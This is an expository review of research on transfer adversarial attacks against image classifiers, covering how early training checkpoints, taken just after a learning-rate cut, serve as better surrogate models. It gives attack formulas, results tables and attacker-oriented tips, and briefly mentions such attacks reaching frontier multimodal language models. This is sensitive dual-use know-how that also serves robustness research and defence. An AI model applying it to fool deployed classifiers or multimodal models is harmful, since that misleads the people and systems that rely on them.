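# Early training checkpoints as surrogate models for transferable adversarial examples

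## Transfer attacks, surrogate models and training schedules

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For an image classifier, which assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that classifiers fail on adversarial images far more often than on images with random noise, even when the noise is much stronger. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues showed that an image computed to fool one network often fools a second, separately trained network. This property, called transferability, lets an attacker fool a classifier without access to its internals. The attacker trains their own network, the surrogate model, and computes adversarial images on it, hoping they will also fool the hidden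 classifier, the target model.

Training a network takes many passes through the data, and the attacker can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after any of them. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) describes full-length training as the default in earlier attacks. Several studies from 2020 to 2023 found that a checkpoint from partway through training often makes a better surrogate than the finished network, sometimes by a wide margin. Nearly all of this evidence concerns convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters.

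### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute on them directly. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but may still be able to send images to the target and see its outputs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, note that a defender can spot such query attacks in the query history because they send a long run of nearly identical images. A transfer attack needs no queries to the target, so hiding the weights and restricting access to the outputs does not prevent it.

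*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi, 2020) adopts the strictest black-box setting, in which the attacker knows neither the target's architecture nor its weights and never sees its outputs, not even a predicted label. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) assumes the same and specifies that the attacker can train a surrogate on the same training data as the target. In both studies the attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as a success.

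These experiments rely heavily on the assumption that the attacker knows the target's training data. Miller and Vosoughi's surrogates and targets learned from the same dataset with the same public training code, and Gubri and colleagues gave their baseline surrogate the same training settings as their targets. The attacker therefore doesn't know the target's weights or architecture, but does know its training data and much of its training recipe. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) object in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* that most transfer research assumes a surrogate from the target's own domain, which an attacker may not have in practice. Researchers have also extended the basic setting beyond the classifiers on which they developed it. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), the surrogates are versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and the targets are frontier multimodal language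 models.

### How the attack computes an image

Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its correct class and $J(x, y)$ the surrogate's loss, which grows as the surrogate assigns less probability to $y$. The attacker wants an image with a high loss that is close to $x$, which usually means that no pixel value may change by more than a fixed limit $\epsilon$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether slightly increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss.

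The standard tool is the iterative fast gradient sign method, I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative method" and which many papers abbreviate to BIM. It starts from $x_0 = x$ and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the same small step $\alpha$. The clipping function then pulls back any value that has strayed too far. For pixel values between 0 and 255 it is

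$$\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}(x') = \min\{255,\ x+\epsilon,\ \max\{0,\ x-\epsilon,\ x'\}\}.$$

With $\epsilon = 16$, a pixel value of 200 can end up anywhere between 184 and 216, while a value of 250 can rise only to 255. Kurakin and colleagues kept $\epsilon$ at 16 or below in their later experiments because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. Most later papers scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so a limit of 16 becomes 16/255.

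How often clipping takes effect depends on the step size and the number of steps. Miller and Vosoughi take 20 steps of 0.005 under a limit of 0.05, enough to move a pixel twice the limit without clipping. Gubri and colleagues take 50 steps of $\epsilon/10$, enough to move it five times the limit. In both cases many pixels can reach the edge of the permitted range early, and the remaining steps then determine which edge each one ends at.

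None of this involves the target. The loop increases the surrogate's loss, and it can move towards a peak that exists only in the surrogate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks. I-FGSM images made with a ResNet-50 as surrogate (ResNets are a widely used family of convolutional networks) fooled that model 99.6% of the time. The same attack fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional design, 36.5% of the time, and Inception-v3, another convolutional network, only 17.7% of the time.

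The momentum version, MI-FGSM, replaces the current gradient with a running total of past gradients, in which older steps count for less, so that the search keeps a steadier direction and is less likely to get stuck on a local peak. In symbols,

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y)\rVert_1},$$

where $\mu$ sets how fast old gradients fade and the denominator, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, puts all steps on one scale. The update then uses the sign of $g_{t+1}$. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark this change raised success against VGG-16 to 57.9% and against Inception-v3 to 37.4%. Momentum alters the climb and leaves the surrogate alone. Choosing a different checkpoint alters the surface that the attack climbs, and an attacker can do both.

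### Training, step decay and checkpoints

Training uses the same calculus in the other direction. The images stay fixed, and the procedure changes the weights $w$ so as to lower the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this on a small random batch of training images at a time:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w L_{\text{batch}}(w),$$

where $L_{\text{batch}}$ is the average loss over the batch and $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice a momentum term usually smooths these updates too. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 128 an epoch comes to about 390 updates. ImageNet, the larger benchmark in this literature, has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

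The learning rate rarely stays constant during training. Most of the surrogate studies use step decay, which keeps the rate high for a few dozen epochs, divides it by a fixed factor (usually ten) and holds the new value until the next cut. Miller and Vosoughi trained on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, starting at 0.1 and cutting the rate tenfold at epochs 30 and 60. A high rate moves the weights quickly but makes them overshoot, and cutting it after accuracy has levelled off typically produces a better classifier. The cut also changes how well the surrogate's adversarial images transfer.

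Checkpoints make it easy to observe how transferability changes during training. Miller and Vosoughi saved the weights after every epoch, computed adversarial images on the saved copies and tested those images on fully trained target models. One training run therefore yields a curve of transferability against epoch. An early checkpoint also requires no additional training, and an attacker who knows in advance when to stop can skip the later epochs.

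### "Fully trained" and "undertrained"

Whether an early checkpoint beats a fully trained surrogate depends on what "fully trained" means, and the main studies define it differently. Miller and Vosoughi define it as the model with the lowest validation loss (loss on images held out from training) for a given architecture, initialization and training procedure. Gubri and colleagues use it for the model at the end of the training schedule.

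With step decay, the two definitions of "fully trained" pick nearly the same network, since the lowest validation loss in Miller and Vosoughi's main experiments always fell between epochs 80 and 89 of 90. Under other training methods, they can pick different networks. When Miller and Vosoughi trained a ResNet18 by SGD without momentum, the lowest loss came at epoch 87. With Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, it came at epoch 27, so a network at the end of a long Adam run is well past its lowest validation loss.

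Miller and Vosoughi call a good early surrogate "undertrained", meaning that it has a higher validation loss than the fully trained model and has gone through fewer training steps. The second condition excludes overfitted models, which have continued to fit the training images after their performance on new images began to decline. The fully trained model has the lowest validation loss by definition, so every other checkpoint meets the first condition, apart from ties. Read strictly, the definition therefore covers every earlier epoch, including the first, when the network has learned very little, but only some of these checkpoints transfer well.

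Other authors use the term early stopping, which in ordinary training means halting before performance on new images gets worse. An attacker instead stops early to get a surrogate whose adversarial examples transfer better. In Gubri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, the surrogate's accuracy on clean images was still rising at the end of training while its transferability was falling, so an attacker who stopped at the most accurate epoch would have stopped too late.

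### Two ways of measuring transfer

Some studies report the target's post-attack accuracy, the share of adversarial images it still classifies correctly, so a lower value means better transfer. Miller and Vosoughi use this measure, as does *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a more recent comparison of surrogates on ImageNet. Others, including Benz and colleagues and Gubri and colleagues, report the success rate, the share of adversarial images the target misclassifies, so a higher value means better transfer.

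On the same set of images the two add up to 100%. The complication is which images enter the count, because a target makes mistakes without any attack. Suppose that its accuracy on clean images is $a$ and its post-attack accuracy is $p$. Over all images the success rate is $1 - p$, which credits the attacker with the target's own errors. The relative loss of accuracy is

$$\frac{a - p}{a} = 1 - \frac{p}{a},$$

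which is also the success rate on the images that the target first got right, as long as the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

One of Miller and Vosoughi's CIFAR-10 targets was a GoogLeNet, a convolutional network. An MI-FGSM attack from an undertrained ResNet18 reduced its accuracy from 94.86% on clean images to 5.62%, a relative drop of 94.07% (94.08% if calculated from these rounded figures). The success rate over all images is 94.38%, so the choice between the two measures hardly matters on this dataset. The accuracy after the attack is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes because the attack pushes the network away from the correct class.

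The choice of measure matters much more on ImageNet. The GoogLeNet target has an accuracy of 69.78% before the corresponding attack and 18.33% after it. The relative loss is 73.7%, but the success rate over all images is 81.7%, of which 30.2 points would be present without an attack. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only on images that all their models classify correctly, and Gubri and colleagues start from 1,000 images that every target classifies correctly. Their success rates are therefore closer in meaning to the relative loss.

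The perturbation limit also differs between studies. Miller and Vosoughi use $\epsilon = 0.05$, or 12.75 on the 0–255 scale, and Gubri and colleagues use 4/255 by default. Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both describe 16/255 as common practice. Transfer depends heavily on $\epsilon$, so success rates from studies with different limits are not directly comparable. In Gubri and colleagues' ImageNet tests, MI-FGSM images from one fully trained ResNet-50 fooled the target models on average 12.3% of the time at 2/255, 26.8% at 4/255 and 46.3% at 8/255.

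| Study and dataset | Epochs | Starting rate | Tenfold cuts at epochs | "Fully trained" | Default $\epsilon$ | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Vosoughi, CIFAR-10 | 90 | 0.1 | 30, 60 | lowest validation loss | 0.05 | post-attack accuracy |
| Miller and Vosoughi, ImageNet | 90 | 0.01 | 30, 60 | lowest validation loss | 0.05 | post-attack accuracy |
| Gubri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 150 | 0.1 | 50, 100 | last epoch | 4/255 | success rate |
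| Gubri and colleagues, ImageNet | 90 | 0.1 | 30, 60 | last epoch | 4/255 | success rate |

Two studies can use the same perturbation limit and still not be comparable. At 16/255, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and an Inception-v3 target, Wang and colleagues report 17.7% for I-FGSM with ten steps, while Zhao and colleagues report 43.6% for PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM, run with enough steps to converge. The studies also used different test images. Comparisons between an early checkpoint and a finished network are safest within a single study, where the attack, images and targets stay the same and only the surrogate's epoch changes.

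## How much early checkpoints help, by dataset, surrogate and target

In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) compared checkpoints as surrogates, much as Miller and Vosoughi did two years later. They used early checkpoints to test their suspicion that a popular way of making classifiers robust worked less well than it seemed.

### Early checkpoints as a test of defences

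The defence was adversarial training, which mixes adversarial images into each training batch so that the network learns to classify them correctly. Running a multi-step attack for every batch is slow, so on large datasets researchers used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step version of I-FGSM, which moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ at once. Networks trained this way resisted FGSM images computed on themselves well. But a network can pass that test without being robust, because it has become a poor source of adversarial images.

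Vivek and colleagues attacked each finished network (the one with the lowest validation loss) with adversarial images computed on its own earlier checkpoints. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, both for 100 epochs with a step learning-rate schedule, and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. On MNIST, which a small network learns within one epoch, they saved a checkpoint every five updates. On all three datasets, the adversarially trained networks did much worse on images computed on early checkpoints than on images from late ones.

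They condensed each curve into its lowest point, the worst-case accuracy:

$$A_w(\epsilon) = \min_i \ \mathrm{acc}\big(M^{\text{best}},\, X_i(\epsilon)\big).$$

Here $M^{\text{best}}$ is the finished network and $X_i(\epsilon)$ is the set of FGSM images computed on the checkpoint from epoch $i$. For the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary adversarial training, the worst-case accuracy was 79.25% at 4/255, 56.09% at 8/255 and 22.87% at 16/255.

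Vivek and colleagues addressed this weakness by also training on adversarial images generated from early checkpoints. They save a copy of the network each time the training loss falls by another 0.2, and stop once it is below 0.5. They then use the copies in turn, for a quarter of an epoch each, to generate some of the adversarial images. On CIFAR-10 this raised worst-case accuracy to 79.28% at 8/255 and 60.81% at 16/255. Saving a copy only at every drop of 0.4 brought back part of the weakness, which they attributed to missing some of the strongest sources.

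Most of these experiments are not transfer attacks in the usual sense, because the early checkpoint and the finished network come from the same run. In one experiment that comes closer, the team attacked networks that had trained on adversarial images from a fixed group of other networks. The attack used checkpoints of a network that had played no part in that training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 15–20% on images from that network's intermediate checkpoints.

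Vivek and colleagues concluded that one-step adversarial training teaches a network to generate weaker adversarial images. That would explain why the late checkpoints in their runs were poor sources, but it would not apply to networks trained only on clean images. They plotted such networks too, but used the plots to compare one-step attacks. Whether ordinary training has a similar effect remained open until 2020.

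### CIFAR-10

Miller and Vosoughi trained five convolutional architectures on clean CIFAR-10 images: ResNet18, GoogLeNet, SENet18, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2. SENet18 is a ResNet18 with added layers that reweight its channels. In DenseNet121, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. MobileNetV2 is a small network designed for phones.

Miller and Vosoughi first studied one pair of ResNet18s, trained separately with the same procedure. They computed I-FGSM images on every third epoch of one network, from epoch 1 to epoch 88, and tested them on every third epoch of the other, for 900 combinations. Images from surrogate epochs 20 to 40 transferred well to almost every epoch of the target, and better than images from later surrogate epochs, so transfer was not best between networks at the same stage of training. An attacker who uses one of these checkpoints therefore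 doesn't need to know how long the target trained.

The main comparison used five fully trained target networks. Huang and colleagues had released four of them with an attack of their own, and Miller and Vosoughi trained the fifth, a MobileNetV2, on the same 350-epoch schedule. They generated adversarial images from the full test set at every other epoch of each 90-epoch surrogate, using six attacks. Three were FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. Two more applied Huang and colleagues' intermediate level attack (ILA) to I-FGSM and MI-FGSM images. ILA modifies an existing adversarial image to increase its effect on one of the surrogate's inner layers. The sixth was the transferable adversarial perturbation attack (TAP), which pushes the surrogate's inner activations as far as possible from those of the original image.

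The early checkpoint did better under all six. MI-FGSM images made with the fully trained ResNet18 (lowest validation loss) reduced a separately trained ResNet18's accuracy on the 10,000 test images to 15.63%, while images made with the checkpoint from the best intermediate epoch reduced it to 2.23%.

Miller and Vosoughi report results for each target separately for every attack except FGSM, for which they give only curves. The post-attack accuracies below are for a ResNet18 surrogate, averaged over their five targets.

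| Attack on the ResNet18 surrogate | Fully trained | Best intermediate epoch |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 25.2% | 3.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 18.6% | 3.0% |
| ILA on I-FGSM | 11.6% | 3.3% |
| ILA on MI-FGSM | 12.1% | 3.4% |
| TAP | 23.6% | 14.0% |

The choice of attack matters a good deal with the fully trained surrogate, where ILA leaves the target model with less than half the accuracy that plain I-FGSM does. With the early checkpoint, the first four attacks differ very little, and I-FGSM, the simplest, does as well as any of them. TAP gained less from the early checkpoint, and its best epoch was not always the same as for the other attacks.

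A large gain could also mean that the fully trained surrogate was unusually bad. To rule this out, Miller and Vosoughi used the released 350-epoch networks as surrogates. The released ResNet18 did slightly worse than their own fully trained ResNet18, so their baseline was fair for a ResNet18. MI-FGSM images from the released network left SENet18 with 17.90% accuracy instead of 16.00%, and GoogLeNet with 29.06% instead of 26.64%.

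The strongest attack from a finished surrogate in Miller and Vosoughi's supplement uses the released DenseNet121, not ResNet18. It applies ILA to I-FGSM and left the ResNet18, SENet18, MobileNetV2 and GoogLeNet targets with between 6.16% and 7.62% accuracy. The early ResNet18 with MI-FGSM left the same four with between 2.23% and 5.62%. The early checkpoint does better on every target, by two to about four percentage points, and with a simpler attack. Miller and Vosoughi report an advantage of seven to ten points over the previous best attack, but that figure compares attacks on the same surrogate.

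The selection method also slightly favours the early checkpoint, because it used results on target models to identify the best intermediate epoch but not to pick the fully trained surrogate. On CIFAR-10 the differences are too large for this to matter much. The best epoch was also the same for all targets under every attack except TAP, so an attacker could find it by testing on their own networks. The early checkpoint's advantage persisted when Miller and Vosoughi varied the surrogate's batch size from 32 to 512.

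Gubri and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 4/255, about a third of Miller and Vosoughi's 0.05. They used a ResNet-50 surrogate to attack ten architectures, including ResNets, DenseNets, two VGG networks, an Inception-v3 and a ConvMixer, a newer convolutional design. Transferability peaked between epochs 51 and 55 of 150 for all ten. They ran the experiment three times, each with a newly trained surrogate and a new sample of images, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The lower limit also makes differences between targets easier to see, because at 0.05 attacks from the early surrogate almost always succeed.

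### ImageNet

The effect carries over to ImageNet, but its size varies far more. Miller and Vosoughi trained the same five architectures there and attacked publicly available pretrained networks, except for SENet18, which they had to train themselves. With a ResNet18 surrogate and a DenseNet121 target, the best intermediate epoch reduced post-attack accuracy from 15.10% to 12.55%. The relative reduction is

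$$\frac{15.10 - 12.55}{15.10} = 16.9\%.$$

In the opposite direction, with a DenseNet121 surrogate and a ResNet18 target, accuracy fell from 17.08% to 5.31%, a relative reduction of 68.9%. The table below gives the same measure for every pair, calculated from the paper's MI-FGSM results. A negative number means the early checkpoint did worse than the fully trained surrogate.

| Surrogate | ResNet18 target | SENet18 target | MobileNetV2 target | GoogLeNet target | DenseNet121 target |
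|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 53% | 58% | 25% | 24% | 17% |
| SENet18 | 47% | 55% | 19% | 22% | 17% |
| GoogLeNet | 37% | 35% | 29% | 44% | 22% |
| DenseNet121 | 69% | 67% | 47% | 41% | 70% |
| MobileNetV2 | −1% | 2% | −16% | 2% | −6% |

Early checkpoints help the ResNet18 and SENet18 surrogates most against ResNet18 and SENet18 targets, which these surrogates already fooled most often. Against the other three targets, the reduction is at most about a quarter. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can't count on the larger reductions.

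Relative reductions in accuracy also look larger when the fully trained surrogate was already good. Between two ResNet18s, the early checkpoint cut the target's accuracy by 53%, from 4.43% to 2.06%, but this was a gain of only 2.4 points in attack success rate. With DenseNet121 as the surrogate and ResNet18 as the target, the success rate rose by almost 12 points, because the fully trained DenseNet121 had been a mediocre surrogate for that target.

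Using early checkpoints can change which architecture is the best surrogate. Fully trained, ResNet18 reduced the average accuracy of the five targets to 13.0%, and DenseNet121 reduced it to 19.1%. With early checkpoints, the averages were 9.4% for ResNet18 and 8.7% for DenseNet121, which made DenseNet121 slightly better. Ranking surrogates only by their finished weights may therefore miss some of the best ones.

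Gubri and colleagues attacked ten pretrained ImageNet networks using a ResNet-50 surrogate. Against the eight convolutional targets, transferability peaked soon after one of the learning-rate cuts at epochs 30 and 60. The peak came at epoch 31, 35, 62 or 67, depending on the target, so no single checkpoint is best against all of them. Choosing a checkpoint is easier on CIFAR-10, where all ten peaks lie within five epochs of each other.

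The average gain was also much smaller, at about 2 points of success rate on ImageNet compared with about 14 on CIFAR-10. Different settings explain part of the gap between the two ImageNet studies. Miller and Vosoughi used MI-FGSM with a limit three times as large, measured accuracy over all images, and selected the early checkpoint by its results on the targets. These differences don't explain why a DenseNet121 would gain so much more than a ResNet18 under identical conditions, so the choice of surrogate must account for some of the variation.

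### MobileNetV2 and adversarially trained surrogates

MobileNetV2 is the clear exception among the ordinarily trained surrogates. On ImageNet, Miller and Vosoughi found that its early checkpoint did worse than the fully trained one against three of the five targets and only slightly better against the other two. The worst result was against another MobileNetV2, where post-attack accuracy rose from 4.55% to 5.29%. MobileNetV2 also showed the weakest effect of the five architectures on CIFAR-10.

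MobileNetV2 is a problem only as a surrogate. As a target it is no harder to fool than the other networks, and adversarial examples from the early ResNet18 checkpoint reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.74%. Miller and Vosoughi attribute the problem to the shape of its loss, which lacks the mid-training drop in curvature they measured in the other four networks.

Undertraining may also help explain the small difference between the early and "fully trained" MobileNetV2 checkpoints on ImageNet. The fully trained one reached 66.11% accuracy on clean images, compared with 71.88% for the pretrained version used as a target. The other four surrogates finished within half a point of the corresponding target or above it. The 90-epoch recipe apparently suited MobileNetV2 badly, so the comparison may have been between two immature networks. Training a MobileNetV2 on a longer schedule would test this.

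Adversarially trained surrogates are the other exception. Miller and Vosoughi trained two ResNet18s with fast adversarial training, which uses FGSM images with random starting points to make networks resist multi-step attacks too. Both reached about 79.6% accuracy on clean images and about 41% under a 20-step I-FGSM attack with full access to their weights. They attacked one network with I-FGSM images made with the other's checkpoint from each epoch and found no advantage for the intermediate epochs. Networks trained on FGSM images without becoming robust to multi-step attacks still showed this advantage to some degree.

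They read this as evidence against Vivek and colleagues' explanation. If adversarial training caused the effect by producing weak sources of adversarial images, the effect should be strongest in adversarially trained networks. Instead, it appears in networks that were never trained on adversarial images and disappears in those that adversarial training made properly robust. The first half of this argument is solid, because the results on clean training show that the effect does not require adversarial training. One-step adversarial training may well make it worse, though.

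The second half is less secure, because the robust networks differed from the ordinary ones in more than their training images. They trained for 45 epochs instead of 90, and their learning rate rose and fell gradually on a cyclic schedule instead of dropping in tenfold cuts. An ordinary surrogate trained with cuts has its best epochs right after one of them, and the robust networks had none. Miller and Vosoughi also trained an ordinary ResNet18 on a cyclic schedule, and its transferability rose and fell with the learning rate, so a cyclic schedule does not by itself flatten the transferability curve. But to attribute the missing optimum to robustness, one would want to compare ordinary and robust networks trained for the same number of epochs on the same schedule.

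Robust networks can be good surrogates even without a mid-training optimum. *Defense That Attacks* compared four small ImageNet architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, as surrogates against eight larger ones. Images from the adversarially trained surrogates reduced the average accuracy of ordinary targets to 26.58%, compared with 32.88% for images from the ordinary surrogates. For adversarially trained targets, the figures were 13.16% and 48.09%. Each average covers 32 pairs, and the same ordering held for attacks between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The ordinary surrogates were pretrained models from a public library, so their training recipes may have differed in other ways.

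Whether a surrogate is robust at all seems to matter more than how robust it is. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard white-box test, and drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and the transferability of the adversarial images made on it lay between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack, and the paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor. But with ten models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.63 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relation, although it rules out a very strong one.

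### Convolutional surrogates against vision transformers

Two of the ten ImageNet targets in Gubri and colleagues' study were vision transformers. ViT-B/16 applies attention across the whole image, and Swin-S applies it mostly within shifted local windows. Against both, the success rate of adversarial images from the ResNet-50 levelled off after the second learning-rate cut and stayed low until the end of training, without peaking.

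Early checkpoints were no better than the fully trained surrogate against these two targets. One possible reason is that whatever makes late convolutional surrogates worse against other convolutional networks does not affect transfer to transformers. Another is that the attack was too weak to show a difference. At 4/255, a basic I-FGSM attack from a ResNet-50 rarely fools a transformer, and when success rates are very low at every epoch, they can differ only slightly between epochs.

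By 2026 researchers had attacks that cross this gap. The four transformer targets in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues are ViT, Swin, PiT, which shrinks the grid of patches in stages, and Visformer, which combines attention with convolutional layers. The success rates below are for adversarial images made with a fully trained ResNet-50 at 16/255, and include two convolutional targets for comparison.

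| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 11.7% | 14.4% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| DRA | 96.8% | 95.0% | 75.3% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.3% |

The basic attacks rarely fool the transformers, even at four times Gubri and colleagues' limit. A convolutional target can be almost as hard to fool, though. I-FGSM's success rate was only two percentage points higher on Inception-v3, which is convolutional like the surrogate, than on Swin.

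Of the two stronger attacks, DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images, and OPS averages gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the attack. OPS fooled ViT 90.6% of the time, still with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so the low plateau in Gubri and colleagues' curves can't be the upper limit on transfer from a convolutional surrogate to a transformer.

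The benchmark doesn't include early stopping, so it doesn't show whether an early ResNet-50 would work better against transformers than a fully trained one. An early checkpoint could add little to OPS at 16/255, which already succeeds more than 90% of the time on every undefended target. It would be more useful to compare the checkpoints at smaller perturbation limits or with simpler attacks. Wang and colleagues warn that many recent methods gain transferability by computing gradients on many copies of each image, which takes a lot of computation. Using an early checkpoint adds no computation to the attack.

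Miller and Vosoughi used only convolutional surrogates, as did Gubri and colleagues, so their experiments don't show whether a vision transformer also makes a better surrogate partway through its training. ViT-B/16 and Swin-S, against which the curves were flat, were used only as targets.

### The target's own training

Most of these results come from targets trained similarly to the surrogate, and a target trained differently may be easier or harder to fool.

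In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) studied how a model's learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size affect its resistance to attack. Lowering the learning rate made models up to 64% more robust to transfer attacks, while raising it made them up to 28% more robust to attacks that query the target. A target trained at a low learning rate should therefore be harder to attack from any surrogate. The checkpoint studies did not vary the target's learning rate, so it is unknown how much of an early checkpoint's advantage would remain against such a target.

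Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision, a public library of pretrained models, has newer ImageNet weights for ResNet that were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. They recommend using those weights to evaluate attacks. Success rates measured on the older ResNet weights may therefore overstate how well attacks work on the newer ones.

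## How learning-rate decay times the peak

In both main studies, the first learning-rate cut comes a third of the way through training. If a surrogate transfers best just after the cut, a standard run therefore can't show whether the peak depends on the cut or on the amount of training completed. Separating these effects requires moving the cut, as Gubri and colleagues did on CIFAR-10.

### Moving the cut

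The reference run trained a ResNet-50 for 150 epochs, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 50 and 100. The best surrogate for each of the ten targets came from between epochs 51 and 55. The average attack success rate jumped after each cut and then declined. At about 390 updates per epoch, the peak came roughly 400 to 2,000 updates after the first cut.

They then replaced the two cuts with a single one, keeping the rate at 0.1 up to a chosen epoch and at 0.01 after that. They trained surrogates with the cut at five different epochs, plus a baseline at a constant 0.1.

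| Cut at epoch | Epochs at 0.1 | Epochs at 0.01 | Transferability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 125 | smaller peak after the cut |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | peak after the cut |
| 75 | 75 | 75 | peak after the cut |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | peak after the cut |
| 125 | 125 | 25 | peak after the cut |
| none | 150 | 0 | plateau, no peak |

The four surrogates whose learning rate was cut at epoch 50 or later reached similar peaks, although the last to peak did so after two and a half times as many epochs as the first. The pattern also held for each target separately. If the number of epochs set the timing, the peaks would have stayed near epoch 50 regardless of the learning rate.

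Gubri and colleagues think the cut at epoch 25 gave a smaller peak because it came before the end of initial convergence, the phase in which the network is still improving quickly. Gubri's doctoral thesis, *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples* (2023), which contains these experiments, therefore limits the finding to cuts made after that phase. Miller and Vosoughi similarly describe a useful cut as one that follows a plateau in validation accuracy. Gubri and colleagues did not test a cut between epochs 25 and 50, so the earliest cut that gives a full peak could lie anywhere in that range.

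In the constant-rate run, transferability rose during initial convergence and then stayed level, so training for 150 epochs doesn't by itself spoil a surrogate. The decline that makes a fully trained network a poor surrogate also follows the cut, starting a few epochs after the rise. Gubri and colleagues' explanation is that at a high rate, SGD's steps tend to overshoot and bounce across a valley in the loss surface, and after the cut they descend into it while the sharpness of the loss drops.

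The experiment used only one architecture and one dataset. Every run started at a learning rate of 0.1, and every cut was tenfold. On ImageNet, Gubri and colleagues ran only the standard schedule. The best epochs for the convolutional targets there also came one to seven epochs after a cut, which is consistent with the decay timing the peak, but nobody moved the cut to test this.

The ImageNet results suggest that the delay after a learning-rate cut depends on more than the number of updates. With batches of 256, an ImageNet epoch takes about 4,700 updates, twelve times as many as a CIFAR-10 epoch. The delay was therefore roughly 5,000 to 33,000 updates on ImageNet and at most 2,000 on CIFAR-10, but the two delays are similar when counted in epochs. As a rule of thumb, an attacker could estimate the delay in epochs, though the evidence comes from two datasets.

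### What "early" means

Here, an early checkpoint is one from soon after a cut in the learning rate, even if that is late in the run. In the run with the cut at epoch 125, transferability peaked when more than 80% of the training was over. A checkpoint from epoch 110 of the same run belongs to the plateau before the cut and transfers less well.

The timing of the decay also determines how much computation early stopping saves. On the standard CIFAR-10 schedule, Gubri and colleagues' early-stopped surrogate came from epoch 54 and took 36% of the computation of a full run. With a single learning-rate cut at epoch 125, early stopping would save less than a fifth. An attacker who controls the schedule therefore has a reason to cut the rate as soon as accuracy has levelled off, but not before.

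Checkpoints from before the learning-rate cut can already be better surrogates than the finished network. In Miller and Vosoughi's test of transfer from one ResNet18 to another, the good surrogate epochs ran from 20 to 40, and the cut came at epoch 30. In their runs with five architectures, transferability improved again after epoch 30, as gradient similarity between surrogate and target rose sharply. So the cut adds to an advantage that the surrogate already has over its finished version, at least for ResNet18 and at their perturbation limit of 0.05.

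The timing of the peak depends on when the surrogate's own learning rate is cut, not the target's. In Miller and Vosoughi's CIFAR-10 experiments, the targets' learning rates were cut at epochs 150 and 250, but the surrogates still transferred best just after their own cuts. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know when, or whether, the target's learning rate fell.

Work on defences also suggests that the target's schedule matters little. In *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024) built targets out of several networks, each trained on its own share of the data. They varied the architecture, optimizer and schedule among the networks, using nine optimizers and five schedules, including step and cosine. Varying the optimizer or the schedule had little effect on how well the combined target resisted transferred images.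 These results are only indirect evidence about a single target, because they come from groups of networks under a strong attack.

*Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) uses "early" differently, to mean the first few training updates. BenShmuel trained two networks from different random weights to tell cats from dogs and measured the angle between their adversarial directions on the same images. The angle started near 90°, as expected for two random directions in such a high-dimensional space. After a single update it was below 40°, although both networks' accuracy was still 50%, no better than guessing.

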